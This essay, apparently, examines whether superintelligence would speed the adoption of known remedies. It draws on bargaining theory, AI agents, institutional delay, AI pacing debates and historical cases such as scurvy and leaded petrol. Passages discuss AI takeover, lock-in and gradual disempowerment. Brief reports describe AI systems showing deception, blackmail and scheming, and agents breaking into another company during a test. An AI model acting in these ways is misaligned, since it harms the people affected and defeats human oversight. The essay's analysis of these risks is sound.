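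AI might also relax some of the assumptions. A system that both sides trusted could examine the shop's accounts, report the likely loss and delete everything else. Owners with large losses would want the check, so refusing it would suggest a small loss. But the accounts won't show how much the shop's owner values a quiet street. And if only the city has an AI that can work out her lowest price, the deal will go through at barely more than that price, so she has good reason to hide her records.

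Money or compulsion would work too. An outside subsidy can make an efficient deal possible, but in this example it must be at least as large as the whole expected gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite also cite rules developed earlier by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. These rules are efficient and need no subsidy, but some participants expect to lose under them. A city could impose such rules if it had the legal power to make owners take part.

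### Promises that nobody can enforce

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave private information as one reason states fight even though war is wasteful. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A c₁ and B c₂. Both prefer peace under any division that gives A between p − c₁ and p + c₂. If the odds are even and each side's cost is 0.1, that range is 0.4 to 0.6. A superintelligence that accurately assessed both armies might help the countries agree on a division.

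Superintelligence would do less about another of Fearon's reasons, the commitment problem, which arises when a deal would benefit everyone but one side can't bind itself to keep it later. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year for three years, and a war now would settle who owns it for all three. Today the odds are even, but from next year A will win nine times out of ten. If B fights now, it can expect 3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. If B waits, A can give it this year's entire yield, but after that A has no reason to concede more than B could get by fighting, which is 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. B would get at most 1.1 by waiting, so it attacks.

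Splitting the yield equally would give each country 1.5 without a war. A would promise an equal split today, but it would have no reason to keep its word next year. Both governments understand this, which leads B to attack.

The water authority's staff are in a similar position. Suppose automation would save the city $10 million a year and cost the staff $4 million a year in wages. The city offers them $5 million a year for the next twenty years. Today they could enforce the deal by going on strike. Once machines run the pumps, a strike will hurt nobody and a later council can stop the payments, so the staff would be wise to refuse. The city could pay the full $100 million in advance, but it would need the money before it had made the savings. Rapid growth or cheaper borrowing would help more with this than a better argument.

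The 100 voters could run into the same problem. The 49 who know they will win could promise 1 to each of the other 51, making the reform attractive to everybody. But after the vote there would be 51 winners, a majority that could cancel the payments.

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Acemoglu used this problem to explain why societies keep bad policies. If rulers and citizens could make binding deals, they could choose whichever policy created the most wealth and then argue over how to share it. But the state enforces contracts, and no one can enforce a contract against it. Citizens may promise a ruler a pension and immunity if he allows a reform that ends his power, but once he has lost power he can't hold them to it. Likewise, while he stays in office, citizens can't hold him to a promise to leave future profits untaxed.

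AI could help people check whether others are keeping an agreement. Suppose two parties each gain 3 a month while a deal lasts and 1 a month after it collapses, but a party that cheats gains 5 a month until the other side notices and ends the deal. Over two years, an honest party gets 72. A cheat who goes unnoticed for 18 months gets 96, but one caught after a month gets only 28. Faster detection can therefore sustain a deal that would otherwise fail.

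It can't do so in every case. Dasdan's conditions for repeated dealings to sustain cooperation include patience, the prospect of dealing again and visible behaviour. AI monitoring supplies only the visibility. The water authority's staff would notice at once if the city stopped paying them, but by then it would be too late. Monitoring works best when the injured side can respond before the other gains a decisive advantage.

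Verification also matters for agreements about AI itself. Dasdan lists it as one of eight ways in which AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. His paper is preliminary, and he wrote it with help from AI, but the difficulty is plausible because software is easier to hide than a missile silo. AI inspectors could make verification easier if developers let them in, though a rival would still want to know who had built the inspectors and what else they might report.

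Software could automatically enforce a deal as well as check compliance. A city could put its payments to the staff in a locked account and have software release them each month, although it would again have to find the money first. But a national government could seize the account. To bind the state, people would have to give a machine powers that the state couldn't take back, which would make the machine close to an independent actor and create new dangers.

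### Bargaining by personal AI agents

The most detailed optimistic proposal is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap. Transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, negotiating, and checking and enforcing a deal, usually make bargaining too expensive, so governments impose blunt rules instead. Krier thinks AI agents, programs that act for a particular person, could make private deals cheap enough to replace many of these rules.

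Each person's agent would first learn what its owner wants, for example that they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, and then turn those wishes into prices. In one of Krier's examples, a family with an asthmatic child asks a high price to let diesel lorries enter its street. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then either pays or takes the detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, everyone's agent drops its price to zero.

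In larger disputes, people would need to bargain as groups. AI agents representing 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution, which would remove most of the difficulty of organising in Olson's theory. When a developer wants to build, each homeowner would privately enter the lowest payment she would accept, and software would combine the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

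Krier proposes two remedies for owners who hold out. An owner would pay a regular tax on the price she claims, so an absurdly high claim would soon become expensive. Any coalition that vetoed a project would have to compensate the people who lost by the veto, and agents would estimate the loss and transfer the money. Escrow and records of past behaviour would enforce most deals, with courts as a backstop. The state would still define rights and prevent violence, and some decisions, such as those about a neighbourhood's character, would be made by equal vote rather than by the highest bidder.

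Under these rules, the shop owner could still refuse the roadworks, but she would then have to pay tax on the figure she named and answer to residents who could show what dirty water was costing them.

The idea has attracted official interest. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research agency, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these transaction costs. (Krier thanks Obadia for comments on his essay, so the two views aren't entirely independent.)

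In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider the same possibility from an economic perspective and are more cautious. They expect agents to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Because an agent costs little to run, it can conduct many negotiations at once and start them early, such as bargaining in January 2026 over a holiday rental for summer 2027. That patience could help in a dispute over a building project, but it could also prolong the dispute, since negotiators sometimes settle because they are tired.

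Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make better market designs practical. Economists have known since 1962 how to match two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. The method needs everyone to rank a long list of options, and few people will. An agent could rank the options from a description of what its owner likes. Agents could also ask awkward questions. A job applicant may be afraid to ask about maternity leave, but if every applicant's agent asks, asking reveals nothing about any one of them. Similar methods could help carry out known remedies, for example by matching clinics with staff or finding out which residents a road closure would hurt most. Shahidi and colleagues explicitly leave superintelligence aside and regard the overall effect on welfare as an open question.

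### Where agent bargaining could fail

Krier expects good agents to become cheap for everyone, and he notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours. In the meantime, he would give poor people vouchers for an agent. But Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent may perform better with more computing power, so its price could rise with the stakes. A water seller with $25,000 to lose would then buy a better agent than a resident with $20 to gain. Shahidi and colleagues do expect the advantage of more computing power to level off eventually. A reader of the essay on the Cosmos Institute's site worries that machines may differ in ability far more than people do, so that someone with a stronger agent could cheat the payment system.

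Misreporting is harder to avoid than Krier suggests. He claims that owners who pool their prices would do best to be honest, because everyone gets the same clearing price and an inflated figure may prevent the deal. But if the project needs every owner, the most reluctant one can raise the price by exaggerating, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem gives little reason to hope that voluntary rules will stop her. His tax and compensation rules may well work, because they make refusal costly, but the bargain is then no longer fully voluntary. If the tax were 2 per cent a year, an owner who claimed $10 million would pay $200,000 a year. That would deter a bluffer, but it would also hit a pensioner who really wouldn't move for less.

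When bargaining takes little effort, there can also be too much of it. Shahidi and colleagues cite the job market, where AI-written applications may flood employers and make it harder to find the right candidate. A planning office that receives 10,000 well-argued objections would have a similar problem. It could use AI to read them, but it would no longer learn much from somebody having bothered to write. One of the Cosmos Institute's readers makes the same point about friction in general, which can show how much people care. Platforms may respond by charging a small fee for each post or application. Planning offices could do that too, but it would disadvantage people who can't afford the fee.

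Before bargaining can start, someone has to decide who has which rights. If the shop owner has a right to an undisturbed street, the city must pay her, but if residents have a right to clean water, she may have to pay them for the delay. Krier concedes that this choice affects both who ends up richer and which deals people make. For example, a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute his land for little money because he needs cash at once. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics, which he describes as slow and captured by special interests. Agents might improve democratic politics, but that reform would have to get past the same voters and rulers as any other.

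Krier also accepts Acemoglu's point that a ruler can break any deal. He argues that public prices and automated audits would make theft and bribery easier to spot and therefore riskier. That should help where voters can remove a government or courts can overrule it, but a ruler who fears neither can ignore the audits. Krier also doesn't claim that bargaining would stop someone who wants to release a pathogen, since such a person isn't looking for a deal.

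### Disagreements that better information won't settle

Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, offers a more modest hope. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens and governments see facts clearly, understand trade-offs and act on them, rather than a machine that solves politics. He cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that more newspaper coverage helped American voters learn about their representatives and made legislators work harder. AI could go further by following council meetings and claiming benefits for people who never got round to applying. This would help most where offices or households lack time and attention.

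Hall lists several defects in present systems. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because they could read the party's website more easily than the newspapers. AI advice on shareholder votes changed when he reworded the proposals slightly. A superintelligence would presumably avoid such mistakes, but a company might still own it, and Hall asks whether an agent would faithfully file its user's complaint against the company that runs it.

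He thinks that many political problems would remain even with faithful agents and accurate information, because they come from conflicts of values and positions that "no amount of intelligence can undo". This may be slightly too strong, because people often disagree about facts and values at once. Some opponents of water fluoridation in Portland may have feared it was harmful, and good evidence could change their minds, though not the minds of those who objected on principle.

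Krier's system would offer a payment or an equal vote to a voter who objects to fluoridation on principle. She may find the payment insulting, and if she loses the vote she will get the fluoride anyway. A clever adviser might do better by changing the remedy, perhaps by having schools give free fluoride toothpaste to families who want it. That would protect many of the same teeth without treating anyone against their will. If the only workable remedy is the one people object to, they will have to accept it or go without.

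## Arguments about a superintelligence that acts for itself or for one holder of power

Krier's agents each work for a different person and have to bargain with one another. A superintelligence might instead pursue its own objectives, or obey a single government, company or ruler. Some writers expect such a system to remove the obstacles that keep known remedies from being used, while others think it would weaken anyone's reasons for using them.

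### "Being smarter" as a cure for coordination problems

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper posted *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the field concentrates too much on alignment, the technical work of making AI systems serve their operators' goals. In his view, alignment is enough for safety only if those operators are responsible and the combined effects of many systems don't cause a disaster. He compared AI with nuclear technology, which reliably produces energy or destroys cities as its users intend, and noted that the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. Casper therefore wanted more work on government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

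One commenter replied that this made little sense. The commenter wrote that once people can control or align systems vastly more competent than themselves, the prospects for coordination change completely, because most coordination problems are "things you can solve by being smarter". The commenter argued that democracy and the internet had already forced governments to change how they work, and that much smarter systems would force further changes within a few decades. The commenter cared whether institutions make good decisions and put no value on keeping the present ones. Casper suspected that the argument depended on a small regime taking over the world. The commenter said it didn't, and thought that smarter systems could solve these problems with more integrity and less harm than people have in the past, but doubted that this would happen.

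The commenter's case can be made stronger. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. One such system would do the work of a whole ministry's lawyers, engineers and negotiators without losing any files. Many institutions are slow because they work around human limits. Committees divide up reading that no one person could finish, and officials apply blunt rules because they can't study every case. If those limits disappeared, much of the delay might too.

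The nuclear comparison doesn't refute this, because a warhead can't draft a treaty or work out what the other side would accept. But the commenter never explains how greater intelligence would solve coordination problems, and some of these persist even among perfectly rational parties, for example when one side can't commit to keeping a deal. A superintelligence might overcome an obstacle by supplying labour, creating new institutions or overpowering whoever refuses, and each possibility would need quite different evidence.

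### Labour that costs almost nothing

The most believable part of the case is that labour would become cheap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold each year if recent trends in hardware and software continue. At a fourfold annual fall, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They warn that more advanced systems may need far more computing power, so the newest abilities could stay expensive for longer.

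At these prices, a permit office could clear its backlog, and a city such as Flint could cross-check its old plumbing records for each house. But Genewein and colleagues leave general robotics out of their forecasts, and people would still have to dig where the records lack the information.

Processing a veto faster doesn't weaken it, and objectors can buy cheap AI labour too. Genewein and colleagues note that in contests such as cyber-defence, falling costs encourage both attackers and defenders to use much more AI. Planning disputes differ from cyberattacks, but they are also contests, so some of the savings would go into fighting them.

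Laboratory safety shows a limit of this route. In the discussion under Casper's post, Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was still studying potential pandemic viruses under the second of four increasingly strict levels of biological precaution, which he considered inadequate. He wanted some people to make the strictest precautions cheaper and easier to use, and others to press laboratories into using them. Cheap machine labour would help a great deal with designing such precautions, but it would help get laboratories to adopt them only if cost was the reason they had been avoiding them.

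### New institutions

A superintelligence could also leave existing institutions in place and set up alternatives alongside them. Suppose it organised a club in which 1,000 households bought water filters together, arranged the maintenance and shared the bill. The finance minister would not have to approve it, and households that disliked the idea could stay out. This works for filters, but a club that wanted a water main would again have to deal with the shop owner.

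Even for coordination problems, a lack of intelligence may not be the obstacle, because solving them already pays extremely well. Uber and Amazon make their money partly by bringing together people who would otherwise struggle to find one another, so clever people have been looking for similar opportunities for years. If intelligence in the human range were enough, somebody should have solved most of the easy ones by now. This is decent evidence about problems a company can profit from solving. It is weaker evidence about supplying clean water to people who can't pay, since nobody was offering a fortune for that, and weaker still about what a machine far outside the human range could do.

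People with harmful aims could use new coordination tools too. Software that helps 1,000 households act together privately would also help companies fix prices or officers plan a coup. The forty water sellers might use it to bring in sellers from the next city.

Sometimes a new institution has to take over an old one's powers, which requires the old one's agreement. The LessWrong commenter is right that pressure from technology has changed governments a great deal, but whether they change in the way a remedy requires depends on who applies the pressure.

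### Control over those who refuse

The last route needs no agreement. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about AI's risks, Amodei imagines 50 million minds appearing in a data centre, each as capable as the system he described in *Machines of Loving Grace*. If this "country of geniuses" chose to take over the world, he thinks it would have a fairly good chance of succeeding. Although it would have no bodies, he points out that it could take control of existing robots and vehicles or speed up the building of new ones. Such a system could certainly lay water pipes. If it arrived, Fukuyama's view that a machine would have no way past the mafias would no longer hold.

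Overriding people is not always wrong. Many governments can compel an owner to sell land for a railway, and few people conclude that the railway solved nothing. But the owner can usually go to court, demand compensation and vote against the government afterwards. Under a system that nobody can resist, she loses those protections, and the planners lose a source of information, since her lawsuit might be how the city learns that the new pipes would flood her cellar. For the voter who objects to fluoride on principle, being forced to accept it is itself the harm.

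The controller must also want the remedy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 cities each need the consent of twenty owners to get clean water, and that each has a 36 per cent chance of getting that consent, as calculated earlier. On average, 36 cities get clean water. If one controller decides for all of them, and there is an 80 per cent chance that it cares about clean water, the average rises to 80 cities. But there is also a 20 per cent chance that no city gets clean water, and no city could then go ahead by itself.

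Amodei treats a hostile AI system and one that obeys a dictator as separate dangers. He rejects the claim that a powerful AI must inevitably seek power, because he thinks it rests on hidden assumptions about how training works. But he reports that companies have already seen deception, blackmail and scheming from their systems, and he concludes that misalignment is a real risk and that nobody can settle the question by theory. Optimists who rely on control have to assume good motives, and neither theory nor testing yet supports that assumption.

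### Rulers who no longer need workers

The "intelligence curse" argument, unlike the earlier ones, assumes only that the controller is selfish, not that they have bad intentions. The name comes from the resource curse, the idea that rulers who get their income from oil have less reason to educate their people or keep them healthy. AI could have the same effect on a larger scale, because a government can prosper while its people are sick if machines produce most of the country's income.

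Suppose a government taxes output at 30 per cent, and clean water for a district would cost $20 million a year. Healthier workers would produce $100 million more a year, of which the treasury would collect $30 million, so even a ruler who cares about nobody would pay for the water. Then machines take over most of the work, and healthier workers would add only $10 million. The treasury would now collect $3 million and lose $17 million. The country may be much richer, but the district is less likely to get clean water.

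If machines also cut the cost of the water to $2 million, the selfish ruler would come out $1 million ahead and pay for it again. The curse therefore depends on whether the value of people's work falls faster than the price of remedies. Remedies that consist mostly of advice or software could get cheap fast enough for the ruler to keep paying for them. Piped water and nursing care seem less likely to.

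Governments have other reasons to help people who produce little. They spend heavily on pensioners, who vote. Elections could protect everyone else in the same way while they last, though a ruler whose soldiers and police are machines may find it easier to cancel elections. The evidence that oil wealth makes countries more authoritarian is also contested. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that relying on oil and minerals did not have this effect. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had hindered democracy since the oil industry's upheavals in the 1970s. If the institutions a country has before a windfall determine how it handles the money, AI would do the most harm to citizens who are already badly served, and they have most of the problems that we know how to fix but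 haven't fixed.

People who warn of the curse think it can be avoided. They want AI tools that make human workers more productive, so that governments and companies still need those workers, and they want many people to own and run the tools. They also want better defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, partly because they expect frightened publics to hand emergency powers to a few officials. They oppose putting the most advanced AI under one authority because, although this could prevent a catastrophe, they think concentrating power in this way would bring on the curse.

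### Institutions that drift away from people

Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without any ruler deciding to neglect them. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and participation. Both kinds of influence weaken as machines replace people in one role after another. Each replacement may be sensible, because a firm that keeps slower human managers loses customers and a state that keeps human analysts falls behind its rivals.

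A water authority could come to neglect poor districts without anyone intending harm. Its new systems clear the repair backlog in a month, as residents wanted. Over the next decade, data centres become its largest customers, and its AI planners direct investment towards them. Residents can still complain, and they get an immediate, polite reply. But the authority doesn't need them as staff and gets little of its revenue from them, so it gives repairs in poor districts lower priority.

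The commenter's reply to Casper also applies here. People with capable, loyal advisers would presumably notice the drift and ask how to stop it. People could also conceivably stay in charge of machines that outperform them. A chief executive, for example, may have a subordinate who is better at every part of the job and still decide what the company is for.

These replies are more convincing about an organisation than about a whole economy. A company whose advisers warn it about the drift still loses business if it alone keeps people in its important jobs, so the warning helps only if it leads to an agreement among competitors. A chief executive's authority depends on laws and shareholders outside the company. If the courts and the shareholders' representatives are drifting as well, it isn't obvious who would enforce that authority. Kulveit and co-authors describe a mechanism but do not measure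 its strength, so the argument supports watching for the drift more than it supports any forecast.

### Arrangements that nobody can undo

Neglect is worse if it becomes permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically possible for AI institutions to pursue the same goals for millions of years. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died, successors wanted different things and officials stopped believing in the regime. Software can preserve a detailed statement of goals without error by comparing copies and replacing any that have changed.

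If a superintelligence made a government impossible to remove, problems that today's institutions are slow to fix might never be fixed. Poor districts neglected by that government could not wait for a successor to help them. But a superintelligence could also protect a good arrangement, such as the payments that the water authority's staff couldn't trust a later council to keep making. Since nobody knows in advance which arrangements will turn out well, it seems wise to make particular promises binding but keep the government replaceable.

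Casper doubts that any small group could gain enough power to lock things in. He writes that power is embedded in complicated global structures that resist being overthrown, and that no country dominated the world even though nuclear weapons could have given one country a form of global control in the 1940s. This history is only partly reassuring, because a conqueror in 1946 would have needed millions of willing soldiers and officials to hold what it had won with the bombs, whereas an army of machines would not have to be persuaded.

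### Problems that arrive faster than institutions respond

Slow institutions may fail even when everyone in them means well. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They write that total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI's contribution rivals that of humans, research as a whole would speed up sharply.

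MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate rapid change by imagining the last hundred years at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The outcome would be the same if everything sped up together, but human thought and legal timetables don't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also compare the speedup to ordinary technological progress in a world where people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

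One of their examples is Pfizer's Covid vaccine, a remedy that was ready to use. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results. They suggest this was possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A superintelligence could have read the trial data in seconds, but the notice period would still have lasted 15 days. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

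An institution can improve a lot and still fall behind. Suppose a regulator receives ten serious new problems a year and settles ten. If AI lets it settle thirty a year, but faster technological change creates a hundred, its backlog will grow by seventy a year. Older problems with known remedies may then get less attention than they do today, because the new ones look more urgent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that faster progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace. They think aligned superintelligence could solve some of the new challenges, and its advice could improve many decisions. Other challenges can't be left to it, either because they arise before it exists or because the chance to deal with them disappears early. Reforming slow institutions takes years, so that work has to begin before superintelligence arrives. Early decisions also set precedents that are hard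 to reverse.

Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will lead. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a contest for all the benefits of advanced AI. Each values the whole at 10, half at 8 and nothing at 0. Before the contest, competing is worth 5 on average and sharing equally is worth 8, so both would agree to share. Once one country knows it will win, it would refuse, because it values the whole more than half. A superintelligence that accurately predicted the winner would therefore prevent the deal. An accurate forecast can defeat a reform in the same way, by revealing who would lose from it.

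By this test, providing clean water for a city could be left for superintelligence, however bad the wait would be for the people who fall ill, but preventing a seizure of permanent power could not. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also like help to arrive sooner, for instance by removing the bureaucracy that makes it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. Removing it is itself a known fix that officials haven't carried out.

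Critics can question how fast AI will change society. Genewein and colleagues allow that AI may be a "normal technology", a view Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended in 2025. Its effects would then be profound but no larger than those of the internet, and slow enough for societies to adapt. Institutions would have more time but less help from AI. The worst case is a short gap between AI that is good enough to improve institutions and AI that is dangerous. If that gap is under three years, a large institutional reform seems unlikely to fit into it, even with AI's help.

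### The developers who agree that they should slow down

The speed problem already affects the leading AI companies, which are the slow institutions in this case. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public letter. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that society might need more time. They also said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools for slowing down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause.

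Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes a blunter comment from Leo Gao of OpenAI, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Other signatories were less sure of the remedy. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. The developers largely agree about the danger, but nobody has yet built the tools for slowing AI development, so the lack of coordination is only part of the difficulty.

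Anthropic had already found a one-sided promise hard to keep. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rule makes sense for a company that believes its rivals are less careful. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause when the race is close, which is probably when a pause would matter most.

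On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made a wider appeal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his reasons and his plan. AI had begun to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that:

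- every leading company should give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it claims;
- companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments should try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

It took nine hours for the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories, all rivals, to endorse a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators. Three days later, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that companies had been privately discussing a new safety body.

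Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given Beijing some cause for suspicion, since he also wanted tighter limits on selling China advanced chips so that it couldn't overtake while others slowed. He acknowledged that even among American companies, some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need support from the government, which had just rejected a slowdown.

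The companies' financial interests made their motives harder to judge. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share sales, although OpenAI said it would hold off for the year while it continued its safety work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* goes further and argues that heavy rules would shut out newcomers who can't afford to comply. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. None of this proves that Amodei is insincere, but it does explain why a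 sincere proposal from the leader of a race is hard to tell apart from a selfish one.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. This is closer to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators than to his proposal to limit the rate of progress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

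The episode is fairly good evidence that understanding a danger and saying so in public doesn't produce coordination. The people involved are very capable, and they have the best AI systems in the world and strong reasons to want a way to coordinate. We can't infer from it whether a superintelligence would find one, because today's systems fall well short of superintelligence and a few months is a short time to reach any international agreement. Pacing is also an unproven remedy, so some of the resistance may come from reasonable doubt. There would be less doubt about fixing water pipes.

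How a superintelligence could help depends on how dangerous each company believes the race to be. Suppose that two companies each get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 5. Racing is then better for each company whatever the other does, so trusting the rival to slow down doesn't help. But if a company thinks that racing ahead alone would be dangerous for itself too, the 5 it expects from doing so might fall to 3. Slowing down is then better for any company that thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow down too. A superintelligence with convincing evidence of the danger could turn the first situation into the second, and reliable inspection could then give each company confidence that its rival will slow down.

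Companies can't easily build that confidence by talking. *LLMs as trusted mediators*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a laboratory which admits it could accept a six-month pause gives its rival an advantage, and that failed talks leave both sides knowing things they can use against each other. An AI mediator might keep such admissions secret, if both sides trusted whoever built it. Outside evaluators do a more limited version of this job by checking conduct rather than intentions. But the competitor has to believe them as well as the host. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and OpenAI may not trust an evaluator paid by its rival.

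## What history shows about the delay between a known fix and its use

The number of human minds has grown several times over since 1800, so history offers a rough test of how much extra intelligence helps with problems people already know how to fix. The political theorist Peter Levine, writing when the world had about 7.5 billion people, puts the growth at about tenfold, though most estimates of the 1800 population are close to a billion, which makes it nearer eightfold. He thinks people are arguably better off than in 1800, but "not clearly and straightforwardly so". People who share a goal still struggle to coordinate, a problem Olson also studied. Brains need food and water, and acting on their ideas takes further resources. Two groups may need the same land, and some people want to dominate others.

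Levine grants that a single computer with the brainpower of a million people would be better coordinated than a million people, and that it could clean up pollution day and night. But he argues that a person with a bulldozer can move more rubbish than a clever little robot, and both need somewhere to put it. Companies and states would also build such computers for conflicting purposes, and somebody would have to coordinate the computers. He adds that AI should be compared with what people already achieve together. For example, thousands of producers and sellers supply a city with about the right amount of bread each day, with no one in charge.

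A great deal has improved since 1800, when about four in ten children died before the age of five. Fewer than one in twenty-five do now. Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, describes the progress as real but very uneven. People learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill them, while methods of educating children hardly advanced.

However, as the number of minds grew, people also burned far more coal and oil, sent more of their children to school and built on what earlier generations had written down. World totals don't show how much each of these causes contributed. Individual remedies are more useful, because historians can often trace what delayed each one.

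### Five remedies

In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. Five pairs got cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water or a spiced paste. The sixth got two oranges and a lemon a day and recovered much faster than the rest. The Royal Navy did not start issuing lemon juice regularly until 1795, 48 years later.

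Lind himself hadn't understood what he had found, so the delay wasn't simply bureaucratic neglect. He blamed scurvy largely on damp air. Fresh citrus rotted, and he recommended preserving the juice by heating it for hours, which destroys so much of the vitamin C that the product barely worked. Gilbert Blane, a well-connected naval physician, helped to end the delay after HMS *Suffolk* sailed to India in 23 weeks without a serious outbreak, on a daily ration of lemon juice. For much of the 48 years, nobody knew how to store the remedy, so scurvy was hardly a problem people already knew how to fix. A superintelligent adviser could have explained how to store it at once. Because the navy still didn't understand the cure, it lost it again in the 1860s by switching to limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on its Arctic expedition of 1875.

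Leaded petrol lasted much longer, although people knew from the start that lead was poisonous. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stops engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. The next year, five workers died after handling the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. At a government conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust would slowly poison the public. A federal committee examined 252 men, found no good reason for a ban and called for longer studies. The government never paid for those studies, and the industry financed most research on lead for the next forty years.

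The producers stood to lose from the removal of lead from petrol and were able to block it, and they also controlled most of the evidence. Their position weakened when another industry changed sides. From 1975 American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and because lead ruins a converter, they needed unleaded fuel. Surveys then found that the lead in Americans' blood was falling along with sales of leaded petrol. Even so, Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in July 2021. Innospec, which made the additive, had admitted in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq. A superintelligence could probably have measured the harm to the public decades earlier, but the producers could have afforded the best one in 1925 and might have used it to defend their product.

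Hardly anybody loses from the remedy for diarrhoea. The illness kills mainly by draining the body of water and salt. A drip replaces them but requires a clinic. A drink can also replace them if it contains sugar, which helps the gut absorb the salt. In a trial in Dhaka that David Nalin, Richard Cash and colleagues published in 1968, cholera patients who drank such a solution needed about 80 per cent less fluid by drip. Three years later, Dilip Mahalanabis ran short of drips in a refugee camp in India and handed out the solution instead. The death rate fell from roughly 30 per cent to under 4. A sachet of the salts costs well under a dollar, yet Unicef's surveys suggest that fewer than half of young children with diarrhoea get them.

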